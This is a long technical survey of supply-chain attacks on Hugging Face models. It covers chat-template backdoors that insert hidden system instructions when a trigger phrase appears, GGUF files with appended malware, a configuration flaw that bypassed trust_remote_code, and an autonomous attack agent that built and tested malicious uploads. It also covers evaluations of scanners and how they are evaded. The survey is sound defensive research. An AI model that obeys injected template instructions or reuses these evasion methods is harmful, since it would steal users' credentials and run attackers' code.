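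Hugging Face counts a model download whenever someone requests a particular file, by default the small configuration file, according to *Models Download Stats*. Requests for only information about the file also count, so a "download" may not transfer any of the model. The totals include repeat requests from the same user. For datasets, however, the site groups everything one internet address downloads within five minutes, according to *Datasets Download Stats*.

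Under the rule for models, the fake repository's total is not hard to reach:

244,000 requests ÷ 64,800 seconds in 18 hours ≈ 3.8 requests a second

One ordinary computer could send that many requests if the site didn't limit them. HiddenLayer doesn't describe how the attackers did it, so this shows only that the cost could have been very low. Likes require accounts, but a repository that reached the top of the list had likes from just 667 accounts, most of them with generated names.

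Harmless software can also raise the download count. A library from the app developer Software Mansion includes a function that, according to Software Mansion's *Function*, is meant to increment the download counter for the company's own models. This may only record genuine use that the site would otherwise miss, but it shows that a program can add to the total without downloading a model from the site.

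Hugging Face may correct some download totals after publishing them. In 2026, users reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* that all-time counts had fallen from one day to the next, and a reply suggested filtering as one possible reason. A correction wouldn't help people who had already trusted the earlier number.

### Taking over an abandoned name

An attacker can also exploit a real publisher's reputation by taking over its old account name. Programs usually fetch a Hugging Face model by its account name and model name, and when an organisation deletes its account, the account name becomes available again. If an attacker registers it and uploads a model under the old model name, programs that still use those names can download the attacker's model instead. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, showed this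 in *Model Namespace Reuse*.

If the original model disappeared with the account, programs that depend on it stop working, which at least warns their developers. Moving the model to another account before deleting the old one is more dangerous. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs keep working even after the organisation deletes the old account. But if an attacker registers the old name and recreates the model there, the redirect stops and the programs start downloading the attacker's files.

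Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models. On Google's Vertex AI, they found models whose publishers no longer existed, took over one of the names and uploaded a model with a reverse shell. Deploying it gave them access to the container running the model. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the machine serving the model. They removed their payloads after both tests. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could register.

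Vertex AI put a green tick beside the models it offered. The tick meant Google had verified that the model could be deployed, but a customer could easily mistake this compatibility check for a security check.

Saraf and Balassiano reported the risk to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. An attacker who registers one of those publishers' names before the next scan might still get through, because the account would exist again. Saraf and Balassiano also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face but reported no equivalent fix from either, and in September 2025 they wrote that the risk remained.

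Developers can protect themselves by pinning a model, which means requesting a specific commit instead of the latest version. Git derives a commit's identifier from its contents, so an attacker who takes over the model's name can't simply give different files the old identifier, and the request fails. Developers can also keep a private copy of the model. Both methods preserve the version the developer first downloaded, so they help only if that version was safe.

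### Hugging Face as a place to store malware

*js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026), published by JFrog that April, describes attackers who used Hugging Face's reputation without offering a model. They disguised a malicious package as a logging tool on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. During installation, the package downloaded a program from a public Hugging Face repository, choosing the version for Windows, Mac or Linux.

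The program recorded keystrokes, monitored the clipboard and let the attackers search the victim's files. It also checked the same repository for updates. When the attackers selected files to steal, the program could upload them to private datasets on Hugging Face, so the attackers didn't need to store most of the stolen data on their own server.

This arrangement probably helps the attackers avoid notice. A company whose staff use Hugging Face can't easily block the site, and a connection to it looks routine. Scan labels don't help much because the victim installs a JavaScript package and never visits the model page.

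The account's owner had uploaded six sports and computer-vision models in February, two months before the malware appeared. Satou could not establish whether the same person uploaded the malware or someone else had taken over the account.

Several of the malware commits carried the name and email address of an engineering executive at Polymarket, a prediction-market company. Satou concluded that the attackers had forged the name to mislead investigators. Forging it required no access to the executive's account, because git accepts any author name.

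## Templates, configuration files and unused bytes, 2025 to 2026

By 2025 pickle files had become harder to use for attacks, because PyTorch's loader refused unapproved functions by default and the big language model developers were publishing their weights as safetensors. Neither change secured the rest of a model's folder. The chat template is still a script, the configuration file still controls the loading software, and a GGUF file can contain bytes that aren't part of the model. Researchers worked out most of the ways to abuse these, and by November 2026 attackers were using those methods on Hugging Face.

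### Hidden instructions in a chat template

A language model takes one continuous text as input, but a chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages. Each message has a role, such as "user" for what the person typed or "system" for standing instructions from whoever set up the program. Before every reply, a template joins the messages into one text and adds markers that show who wrote what. Most templates use Jinja2, a formatting language with conditions and loops. For example, the template for a model that can call outside tools needs a condition so that it lists tools only when there are some.

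Jinja2 can also call Python's own functions unless it is restricted, so researchers first worried about templates that run code. In 2024 Patrick Peng found that a malicious template could do so while a program was loading the model. The usual protection is a sandbox, a restricted engine that lets the template handle text but blocks more powerful operations. JFrog reports that llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, has been safe from this attack since version 0.2.72, and that Ollama, another program for running models locally, isn't affected. Developers still sometimes forget the sandbox. According to Cyber Security News, SGLang, a server for language models, used the ordinary engine in its function for ranking documents, a flaw now listed as CVE-2026-5760.

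Hugging Face checked GGUF templates for the same danger in 2024. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the check fetched only the start of each file, ran the template in a sandbox and searched its text for suspicious strings.

A sandbox is no help against a template that only writes text. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, define such an attack with a trigger phrase and a hidden instruction. In words, the poisoned template produces:

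- hidden instruction + normal text, if the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase;
- normal text, if it doesn't.

The template inserts the instruction as a system message ahead of the operator's own, and models learn in training to give system messages the most authority. The user never sees the addition, because the chat window shows the messages rather than the text the template makes from them. The template engine can't forbid this, because ordinary templates also need to test conditions and add text.

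This is a backdoor in the same sense as the ones that attackers train into weights, but it requires no training data and almost no computing power. The attacker needs only a copy of someone else's model and an account to republish it from. The change adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds. Comparing the weights with the original won't reveal the backdoor, because the weights are unchanged.

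### Pillar Security's demonstration

*LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, July 2025) showed that a model's template can carry a backdoor. Fogel, who works at the Israeli company Pillar Security, demonstrated this on one model, Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini. The altered copy told jokes and answered general questions as usual. When someone asked for a web page, the template added an instruction that made the model include a malicious script in the page.

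The demonstration also exposed a weakness in how Hugging Face displayed templates. A GGUF repository usually offers the same model in several files, each with the weights rounded to a different number of bits. The site displayed the template from the first file only. An attacker could leave that template clean and poison the others, so a visitor who checked the template on the website could still download a file with a poisoned one.

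Pillar reported this to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later Hugging Face replied that the issue was how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the point in future designs. The developer of LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, replied on the day it received Pillar's report that users are responsible for reviewing and downloading trusted models.

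Hugging Face's answer is defensible in a narrow sense, since the page worked as designed and nothing ran that shouldn't have. But most people have no other convenient way to read a template, and showing one file's template as if it applied to every file is likely to mislead them. LM Studio's answer is harder to accept, because its search screen didn't show templates at the time. The program loaded whatever template came with the file, so users had nothing to review.

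Pillar's post calls GGUF the ".exe" of AI, but Pillar also sells a product that flags malicious templates. The post prompted Splunk to examine public templates, and the resulting survey, *Trust at Inference Time*, is more measured. Splunk found the post alarming because it showed how little most users can see of the instructions their models receive, not because it had uncovered a widespread attack.

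Some people who run a GGUF file don't depend on its template, because many basic models, as Fogel points out, work with templates built into the software. Models that call tools or process images more often need their own templates, and a hidden instruction can do the most damage with these models.

### Tests on eighteen models

Fogel and colleagues tested how reliably the attack works on 18 models from seven families, using four inference engines, the programs that run the models. In one test, the hidden instruction was to give wrong but plausible answers. When the trigger phrase was present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In another test, the models were instructed to include the attacker's web address in their replies, and did so more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger phrase, the researchers measured no loss of quality, as expected, since the template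 then produces the same text as it did before it was altered.

These figures mostly measure how readily the models follow instructions. The models followed an attacker's instruction because it arrived in the system message, where legitimate instructions also appear. Fogel and colleagues suggest that better instruction-following may therefore make models easier to exploit in this way. Training seems unlikely to fix that, because nothing in the finished text distinguishes an attacker's system message from an operator's.

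Poisoned templates can do more harm when a model runs in an agent, a program that lets it use tools such as a web browser or a command line. In 3,868 test runs across two benchmarks, the templates redirected the agents' tool use and got past every defence the benchmarks offered against planted instructions. The defences failed because they inspect what comes in from users and tools, while the template adds its instruction after that point. The attack also worked on two agent programs in real use, BrowserUse and OpenHands, where it extracted credentials and got malicious code into software.

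*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a related attack on models that classify text, in which the template adds the backdoor instruction to the system prompt. If the template always includes the instruction and relies on the model to detect the trigger, it wouldn't need an "if" statement, and a scanner that looks for unusual conditions could miss the backdoor.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded files with poisoned templates to Hugging Face, and none of the automated scans flagged them. That isn't surprising, since the scanners look for code that attacks the computer and these templates contain none.

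The problem seems manageable, though, judging by the paper's count of templates. In April 2026 Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, but these contained only 3,130 distinct templates, or about one for every 57 repositories. That is few enough for people to read. A hosting site could keep a list of reviewed templates and mark any file whose template isn't on it, which is close to the allowlist that Fogel proposed in 2025. This would produce some false alarms, because people often correct mistakes in a developer's template, but an unfamiliar template in a copy of a famous model would still be worth checking.

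### The switch for a publisher's own code

The configuration file can cause code to run more directly. When a publisher has added Python files to the folder, an entry in the configuration file identifies which classes to load from them. The loading software imports those files to build the model, and importing a Python file runs it.

In Hugging Face's Transformers library, users can allow code from a model's repository, rather than the installed library, to run by turning on an option called `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. Companies write rules against turning it on, and some tools search a company's software for places where a programmer has done so.

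A user who turns on the option to run a model's accompanying code, even to get one missing class, lets every line of those files run with the user's own privileges. Unless the user has pinned a commit, that includes lines the publisher adds later. But a user who left the option off had good reason to think that a downloaded model could not run its own code.

### How a configuration setting got round the switch

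Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes CVE-2026-4372, a flaw that for about six months let a configuration file run code from the internet even when the option to allow such code was off.

The flaw came from several decisions that were harmless separately. In March 2025 Transformers gained the ability to fetch kernels, small packages of fast code for a model's heaviest calculations, from their own repositories on Hugging Face. An internal setting chose which code to use for attention, the step in which a language model relates words to each other. If its value looked like a repository name, the library downloaded the package and imported it. The library also copied every entry in a model's configuration file into the model's settings, including internal ones. A publisher could therefore use the configuration file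 to fill in the internal setting and make the user's machine import a package of the publisher's choice.

Hugging Face's developers had anticipated part of the danger. The library removed the internal setting when it saved a configuration file and cleaned up the public version when it read one. But it did nothing about the internal setting when reading a file, which was the dangerous case.

Such a model would have been hard for a scanner to detect. The weights can be ordinary safetensors, the folder contains no Python, and the only trace is one extra line among dozens of settings. The code sits in a different repository, so any scanner that checks each repository only by its own contents will miss it. Zhou had used the same separation in 2024 to hide a pickle.

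The flaw affected Transformers from version 4.56.0, released on 29 August 2025, through the 5.2 series, but only on machines with the optional `kernels` package installed. Version 5.3.0 fixed it on 4 March 2026. Pluto complains that the release notes gave the fix one inconspicuous line. Its download figures support the complaint, since fixed versions didn't overtake vulnerable ones until 5 April, and about 23% of weekly downloads were still vulnerable almost three months after the release. The press didn't cover the flaw until early June, when *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) listed cloud credentials and login keys among the things at risk.

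SiliconANGLE (2026) repeated Pluto's estimate of 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions. The attack also needed the `kernels` package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, less than 1% of the larger figure. The smaller figure is a much better guide to how many machines could have been attacked, although neither is a count of machines, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Pluto Security replies, in effect, that `kernels` is typical of well-equipped servers with valuable credentials on them, which seems right and is a reason to take the smaller figure seriously.

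The safeguard has also failed in at least one loader besides Transformers. In October 2026 Fogel published *Trust Disabled, Code Executed*, a report on Unsloth, a tool for fine-tuning models.

### Five models among 3.27 million repositories

Until late 2026 poisoned templates were known mainly from researchers' tests. On 26 November a security project called Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, and the next day Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported five malicious ones from two accounts. The scan read the templates without running them, 572,184 in all according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), which also breaks down the downloads:

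| Account | Model | What the attacker had added | Downloads by 27 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | a 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 | Windows malware after the weights, later a poisoned template | 1,488 |
| Mir2k | Inkling-2-Mini | the same malware, compressed, later a poisoned template | 458 |
| timdedid | three identical copies of a small Qwen3 | a template with orders for agents | 482 |

All five were advertised as "uncensored" or with a similar word, meaning somebody had removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Such models rarely come from the original developer, so visitors usually have no official account to compare with and expect to see an unfamiliar name on the page.

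The timdedid template inserted a fake system directive whenever the user's message contained "What is". The directive told an agent with access to PowerShell, the Windows command line, to download a script and run it covertly. Backdoor researchers usually pick a rare trigger to avoid discovery, but this one would activate in almost any conversation. It had little effect on people who only chatted with the model. With an agent, the attack worked only if the model complied and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, and nobody has publicly said what it did.

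Mir2k combined a template with data hidden in the model file. A GGUF file starts with a header and a table that gives the position of every array of weights. Software such as llama.cpp reads only the arrays listed in the table, so it ignores the complete Windows program that Mir2k appended after the last one. This method is cruder than hiding data inside the weights, which it leaves unchanged. The program couldn't start by itself, so the template included an instruction for the model to begin every reply with a line of PowerShell. If a user copied and ran that line, it would extract the program from the model file and launch it.

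The malware, which its author called "ollie", stole passwords saved in browsers, targeted two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, recorded keystrokes and could use the webcam. It also mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 victims in the post's title but acknowledges in the text that downloads aren't people. The number of infections is probably far lower. Nothing happened to users who loaded a Mir2k model but ignored the strange line at the top of each answer, or who ran it on a Mac. Some of the downloads also came before that line existed.

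Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so the five malicious ones were about one in 45,000. *Canary*, an unsigned audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, reports 24 malicious templates. The audit is undated, so the site may have removed some of them before November. Its definition also seems broader, covering any template that suppresses content or changes its behaviour according to what the user typed. Counts of malicious pickles in 2024 differed for the same kind of reason.

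### A template that changed after the upload

Mir2k's account created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and were named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B, presumably so that the account would appear in searches on release day. The account uploaded the two real files on 22 and 24 November with clean templates. On 26 November it replaced both templates, and about nine hours later it replaced them again with a version that could find the model file in more places on the victim's disk.

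Anyone who inspected the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. A company that approved a model once and then let its servers fetch the latest version would have received the poisoned template without another check. Pinning the commit would have prevented this, but the pinned file would still have contained the inert malware.

The delay can't fully explain why Hugging Face's own scanners missed the attack, because they run again on every new commit and could have examined the changed files. ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus nor pickle scanners raised an alert on the live files. File size may be part of the reason. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), citing Hugging Face's documentation, says the site's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. Nine billion weights take up about 4.5 GB even at four bits each, so the more popular of the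 two files was probably too big. It also ended in half a megabyte of filler, so a tool that checked only the last few kilobytes would have missed the malware. In the other file, compression hid the malware's signature.

A much simpler check would have caught both files on the day they went up, because the header of a GGUF file already determines how long the file should be:

expected length = start of the weights + end of the last array

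Nothing except a little padding should come after that point. Checking for extra data requires no knowledge of malware and doesn't depend on the template, so the attacker would have gained nothing by waiting four days to change the template. The safetensors loader makes a similar check. Programs that run GGUF files don't, but Hugging Face could check the files for them.

Templates need a different remedy because publishers can have good reasons to change them at any time. In a safetensors repository, the template is usually in its own text file, so anyone can see in the history which lines the publisher changed. In a GGUF file, it is embedded in several gigabytes of binary data, so a new template looks like a new upload of the whole model. If Hugging Face displayed each file's template and any changes since the previous version, a system message about PowerShell would be hard to overlook.

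Users can supply a template they have read instead of the one in the file. Malspark also released a free tool, gguf-radar, that looks for both tricks and rebuilds a clean file with the same weights. KIberblick advises reading the tool's code first and running it in isolation, since its repository was two days old at the time.

### The takedown and the copy on Ollama

All five repositories were still online when Düzgün's report came out on 27 November. Faisal says Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day for breaching its content policy, and puts the final download count at 2,807. That is 379 more than in the report, although some of the increase may come from researchers downloading samples.

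Disabling a repository does not remove copies on people's disks or on other sites. The timdedid account had also published its model in Ollama's public library, where KIberblick found it still available on 29 November, with 173 downloads. Its hash matched that of the malicious file in Düzgün's report, so it was the same model.

That case would have been easy to prevent. Ollama identifies model files by hash, and Düzgün had published the hashes two days earlier. If the big repositories shared a list of files they had removed for malware, each could block exact copies without analysing them. An attacker could get round the list by changing one byte, but this one had not changed the files.

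### Models uploaded by an AI agent

Two days before the Malspark scan, JFrog had reported another attack on Hugging Face, this one run largely by an AI agent. Hugging Face had already dealt with such an attacker. In July 2026, it disclosed a breach of its own systems that began when its servers processed a malicious dataset. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that an autonomous agent carried out the intrusion from start to finish, and that the company had seen no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

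The agent in the November case belonged to ARTEX, an open-source system for penetration testing (attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses). Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, explains that ARTEX came out in July 2026. It coordinates a group of agents and works with whichever language model the operator connects. Investigators found traces of it after breaches at South Korean financial institutions in the autumn, and Microsoft reported that a group aligned with the Chinese state had also used it.

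ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. On 24 November a new account uploaded what looked like a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2. The upload contained no usable model, only several ways to deliver the same payload. The configuration file pointed to malicious Python files, two pickle files held a second copy of the code, and the chat template contained code meant to escape its sandbox.

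Current software blocks most of these. PyTorch refuses to load the pickles by default, Transformers runs templates in a sandbox, and the Python files work only if the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`. The pickles and the template could therefore succeed only against old or carelessly configured installations, while the configuration file needed only the user's consent. An attacker who tried every method and kept what worked would end up with the configuration file, and the account's later upload relied on it.

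The payload collected passwords and access keys from the machine that loaded the model and saved them to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. It first ran fourteen seconds after the upload, on the agent's own machine. The agent had not removed its own secrets before testing, so it published its OpenAI key, database password and task list. JFrog could tell from these that ARTEX was running on GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, through a reseller. JFrog has high confidence that the agent built, uploaded and tested the models. It is unknown who was directing the agent.

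Over the next few hours the account uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to find out how particular loading software would handle them. Five hours after the first upload, the account changed its name and published a fake Mistral model. This one had no weights, so there was no pickle to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The payload looked for folders and services that suggested one company's system for serving models.

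A missing set of weights is a weak warning sign on Hugging Face, because many repositories are empty and many people upload a configuration file before the weights are ready. It is also normal for the configuration file to refer to code if a model has an unusual architecture. A scanner would have had to read the Python and flag it for collecting the machine's passwords, which a model has no reason to do. That isn't difficult for an ordinary Python package scanner, and JFrog has published detection rules for this payload.

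Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. The destinations for stolen data contained only the agent's own test, so ThreatRoundup identified no real victims.

Vehent argues that AI companies can't stop attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines, because those attackers have no account to close. This operator was more exposed, having used a commercial model and leaked the key to it. But the agent tried four kinds of file and revised its approach within an afternoon, and only the simplest version drew no warning.

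## How much scanners catch in 2026 tests

The attacks that got past Hugging Face's scanners show that failures happen, but not how often. Several teams tried to measure this in 2026, most of them by testing a scanner they had just built. In February, *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) presented a classifier trained on pickle files. In June, *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* introduced RE-MOAT, a dynamic scanner from the Milan team that had tested Hugging Face's labels. Qin and colleagues presented DITTO in October, and Ali and Case presented ModelShield in November. Only Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), who work at eBay, tested tools they hadn't made. In August, they compared three open-source scanners in *Beyond F1*.

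Each team reported these results for its own scanner:

| Scanner | Method | Main labelled test | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePickle | classifier trained on opcode counts | 727 pickle files from Hugging Face | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| RE-MOAT | runs the model | 334 models | 0% or 26.2%, depending on the definition of malicious | 0% |
| DITTO | traces the pickle, then asks a language model | 1,051 pickle files | 0% | 0.7% |
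| ModelShield | runs the model | 336 models | 44% | 0% |

All four teams also tested on the models that PickleBall's developers collected, so much of the evidence comes from the same 80 or so malicious files.

### How often the labels are right

Qin and colleagues surveyed 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). *PickleBall* had reported 44.9% in March 2025 for repositories with similar download counts, but its sample included older models. The difference suggests that publishers of new models mostly avoid pickle, but it isn't evidence that anyone has replaced the old files.

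The team picked out 10,125 files with extensions that pickle files often use and looked up Hugging Face's pickle scan result for each:

| Result on Hugging Face | Files | Malicious files found by manual inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | not inspected |
| Caution | 2,998 | not inspected |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0 |
| No valid result, pickle | 685 | 0 |
| No valid result, not pickle | 580 | not applicable |
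| No valid result, inaccessible | 1 | not applicable |

Every "unsafe" label in the survey was therefore a false alarm. Most of the 21 files were fine-tuned YOLO models that use `getattr` to rebuild themselves. This is worse than the 96% error rate that JFrog reported for the site's pickle warnings, but popular repositories are unlikely to contain malware, since few malicious models reach 1,000 downloads a month. Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98% of "unsafe" flags across the site are wrong. They don't show how they calculated this figure, and they rely partly on the manual checks by Zhao and colleagues.

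When Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan themselves on the 685 pickle files without a result, it finished scanning 98.4% of them. Hugging Face uses the same tool, so most of the missing labels probably come from the way the site runs its scans, not from files that PickleScan can't read.

The survey does not measure how many malicious files carry a "safe" label, because nobody inspected those files. Ali and Case provide some evidence. When they checked the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found on Hugging Face, the site had fully flagged six and partly flagged one. They consider two of the 41 real malware. The site had flagged one of these, which collected information about the computer and sent it to a remote server. It had not flagged the other, the reverse shell that stayed up for three days.

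The miss rate was 34 in 41, but about 35 of the 41 have names that identify them as tests, with words such as "bypass", "poc" (for proof of concept) or the name of a scanner. Many of the uploaders were trying to get past the same tools that Hugging Face uses. The figure shows that people who set out to evade the labels often succeed, but it isn't the miss rate for ordinary malware.

Detection doesn't always lead to removal. In September 2026, 29 of the 41 models were still online, including the one that sent data to a remote server. JFrog tells its customers that it may flag models that Hugging Face passes, and vice versa.

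### Judging a function by its use

Most of these false alarms come from judging `getattr` by its name alone. DITTO looks at what the file does with the function.

DITTO first lets the real framework open the file. PyTorch, for example, unpacks the archive and finds the pickle inside, and DITTO takes over just before PyTorch would load it. This avoids the gaps that let compressed files and old archive formats past other scanners. DITTO then steps through the opcodes on an imitation pickle machine. When the file imports or calls an unfamiliar function, DITTO puts a placeholder on the stack instead of running the function, and records which later steps use the placeholder.

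A full record averages nearly 3,000 steps, most of them routine. DITTO keeps only the steps connected to functions outside PyTorch's allowlist, which cuts the text by 89%, and passes them to a language model, by default a version of DeepSeek-V4. The language model classifies the steps as an ordinary rebuild or an attack. For one YOLO model, it correctly identified `getattr` as fetching the part that produces detections. For a malicious file with 258 steps, it received only the two relevant ones, in which `eval` ran text supplied by the attacker.

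Tracking the machine's state also showed that scanners can miss attacks that use pickle's extension registry, which maps numbers to functions. A malicious file can first change the registry so that a number refers to a dangerous function, then import the function by number. Qin and colleagues made two such files. ModelScan read both and reported nothing, and Fickling crashed. PickleScan didn't work out which function the number would fetch, and flagged both files only because it didn't recognise the module that holds the registry.

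The team tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, a collection they call PickleBench. (Pradhan and colleagues gave the same name to a different collection, the 3,000 malicious files in the ShadowPickle test.) DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and flagged an average of seven harmless ones over three runs. PickleScan also caught every malicious file it could read, but it flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. It flagged 177 of the 706 files that came from the survey.

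That comparison somewhat favours DITTO. The 706 files are the 685 that had no valid result on Hugging Face plus the 21 that the site had wrongly marked as unsafe. Hugging Face uses PickleScan to check pickle files, so those 21 were almost certain to count against PickleScan.

DITTO's score also depends heavily on the language model:

| Language model | Malicious files missed, of 92 | Harmless files flagged, of 959 |
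|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (default) | 0 | 7 on average |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 24 | 3 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0 |

These are all small, cheap models, and a stronger one might do better. But an attacker can put text in the file for the language model to read, including instructions to ignore the attack. DITTO's developers tried this once, hiding a payload and a reassuring message among more than 800 harmless steps, and DITTO still caught it. A single test by its own developers is weak evidence that the scanner resists such manipulation. Even the default model contradicted itself in seven of the 20 false alarms across the three runs, describing the file as an ordinary rebuild and then labeling it malicious.

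DITTO also treats functions on PyTorch's allowlist as routine, so it would presumably miss ShadowPickle's tampered package, which uses an allowlisted name to avoid detection. Qin and colleagues exclude that case by assuming the user's machine is clean before it loads the model.

### Counting opcodes

SafePickle calculates the share of each opcode in a file, such as 12% for one and 3% for another, and ignores names. A random forest, a standard classifier, then learns which mixtures are typical of malicious files. Checking a file takes less than a millisecond, and the system caught all nine of the disguised files that Ohayon and colleagues recreated from the work of Liu and colleagues.

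I doubt this would hold up against an attacker who knew about it. A payload can be a few opcodes in a file of thousands, which would barely change each opcode's share of the total. Many demonstration files contain little besides the payload, so a classifier could do well on them by learning to recognise nearly empty files. Ohayon and colleagues leave tests against deliberately altered opcode counts to future work.

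Their headline numbers need correcting too. They use F1, a score that combines precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, with recall, the share of malicious files that get flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The SafePickle paper reports an F1 of 90% for its scanner on its own data. The published rates are consistent with a test on 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, in which SafePickle caught 14 malicious files and raised four false alarms. Those counts give a precision of 78%, a recall of 88% and an F1 of 82%. The F1 reaches 90% only when averaged with a second F1 that treats the harmless files as the target. PickleScan's published scores match the ordinary formula, without this averaging, so the two scanners' F1 scores are not directly comparable.

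The problem is larger on PickleBall's models. SafePickle caught 93% of the malicious ones but flagged 39% of the harmless ones. Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 score of 81% for SafePickle, but the standard formula gives about 59%. PickleScan scored 87% on the same models.

### Watching what the model does

Cato Networks (2025) argued that models should be run in a sandbox because nobody can list every dangerous function among the millions written in Python. ModelTracer had already sandboxed models, but it couldn't distinguish the model's system calls from the framework's.

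ModelShield labels each system call with the model load that caused it. When a framework's loading function starts, ModelShield gives that load an identifier and stores it in the Linux kernel with the number of the thread doing the work. (A thread is one of several tasks that a program runs at once.) Whenever that thread makes a system call, a probe in the kernel records the call and the identifier. If the thread starts another thread or program, the probe copies the identifier to it. Ali and Case used these records to trace the reverse shell through four processes back to the model that had started it.

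ModelShield then compares the recorded calls with 195 attack patterns, which usually require more than one suspicious step. In a typical pattern for password theft, the model must open and read a sensitive file, connect to another computer and send data. Some patterns also require the amount sent to be close to the amount read, allowing for encodings that make data longer. Without these requirements, ModelShield could mistake a harmless model for a malicious one because it reads a network settings file and then downloads its weights.

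RE-MOAT instead lists the actions a model may take and reports any others. To build the list, its developers ran about 1,600 harmless models and recorded the actions each framework needs to load models and make predictions. The list has only 27 distinct entries, such as reading the model's own file. RE-MOAT loads the usual libraries before it starts monitoring, so it doesn't report their start-up activity. It detected all 31 demonstration attacks, most of which used known flaws in Keras.

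In its trial on Hugging Face, RE-MOAT loaded 77,974 model files and flagged 23. The developers inspected all 23 and found malicious behaviour in each, from system commands to reverse shells. They had to leave out another 10,815 files, mostly because of missing packages. They also only loaded the models, so the trial would have missed a payload that runs only when the model makes its first prediction.

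ModelShield's large scan covered 145,000 models from three sites and also made predictions with them. Ali and Case then ran four static scanners on the 41 malicious models it had found:

| Scanner | Caught, of 41 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 29% |
| PickleScan | 23 | 56% |
| Fickling | 33 | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 93% |

ModelAudit, an open-source scanner that covers many model formats, hung on the three it missed. ModelShield's detections defined the sample, so its 41 out of 41 isn't a detection rate. The many uploads designed to get past ModelScan and PickleScan also partly explain the two lowest scores.

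Ali and Case made a fairer check on 10,000 of the models by inspecting everything that any static scanner had flagged. Eight models were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five. Of the three it missed, two crashed the framework before the payload ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it. By 19 August, continued scanning had found another 105 malicious models among 224,164, including two more that Ali and Case call real malware. ModelShield detected one of these two within an hour of its upload, but it already had 126 downloads, most of them probably by automated systems.

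### What running a model can't reveal

ModelShield misses payloads that wait for a certain date or input, those that need a missing package, and those written for Windows, because its machines run Linux. On PickleBall's models, it missed five malicious files because packages were missing, and caught all five once Ali and Case had installed those packages. RE-MOAT's developers don't claim that it would withstand an attacker who tries to detect the monitoring. They know of no uploaded model with code to detect it, but attackers have had little reason to add such code while the main repositories relied on static scanners.

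ModelShield also seems unable to detect attacks through chat templates. Its list of supported formats doesn't include GGUF, the format of the five models that Malspark found in November, and Ali and Case don't discuss templates. ModelShield feeds text models made-up tokens instead of a conversation, so a template would probably never run. Even if one did, a hidden instruction produces no unusual system call.

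ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with 0.07 seconds for PickleScan, and one copy can process about 4,856 models a day. Hugging Face gains a little over two thousand models a day, so a few copies could handle new uploads and many of the changes to old ones. Scanning the existing 3.2 million models would take one copy about 22 months, or 22 copies about one month. These estimates exclude download time. The test also excluded files over 5 GB, including the full-size weights of many language models.

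### Why the same scanner gets different scores

ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 malicious files in PickleBall's collection, but most of these misses depend on how "malicious" is defined. Twenty-three of the missed files ran normally and did no harm, and 16 of those only printed a message. Another was harmless and mislabeled, and four were broken.

RE-MOAT relabelled 21 of the same files as harmless, so its table gives two miss rates, 0% with the new labels and 26.2% with the original ones. DITTO's 24 misses with GPT-4.1-nano were also obvious demonstrations that did no damage. It is reasonable to label such files either way. A file that prints "hello" can't hurt the person who loads it, but a repository has good reason to flag it, because it proves that its uploader can run code and could replace it with a real payload later.

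The choice of harmless files matters even more. PickleScan's false alarm rate ran from nothing to everything:

| Test | Harmless files | Flagged by PickleScan |
|---|---|---|
| Pradhan and colleagues, models that Hugging Face hadn't flagged | 3,000 | 0% |
| Ali and Case, PickleBall's models | 252 | 6.3% |
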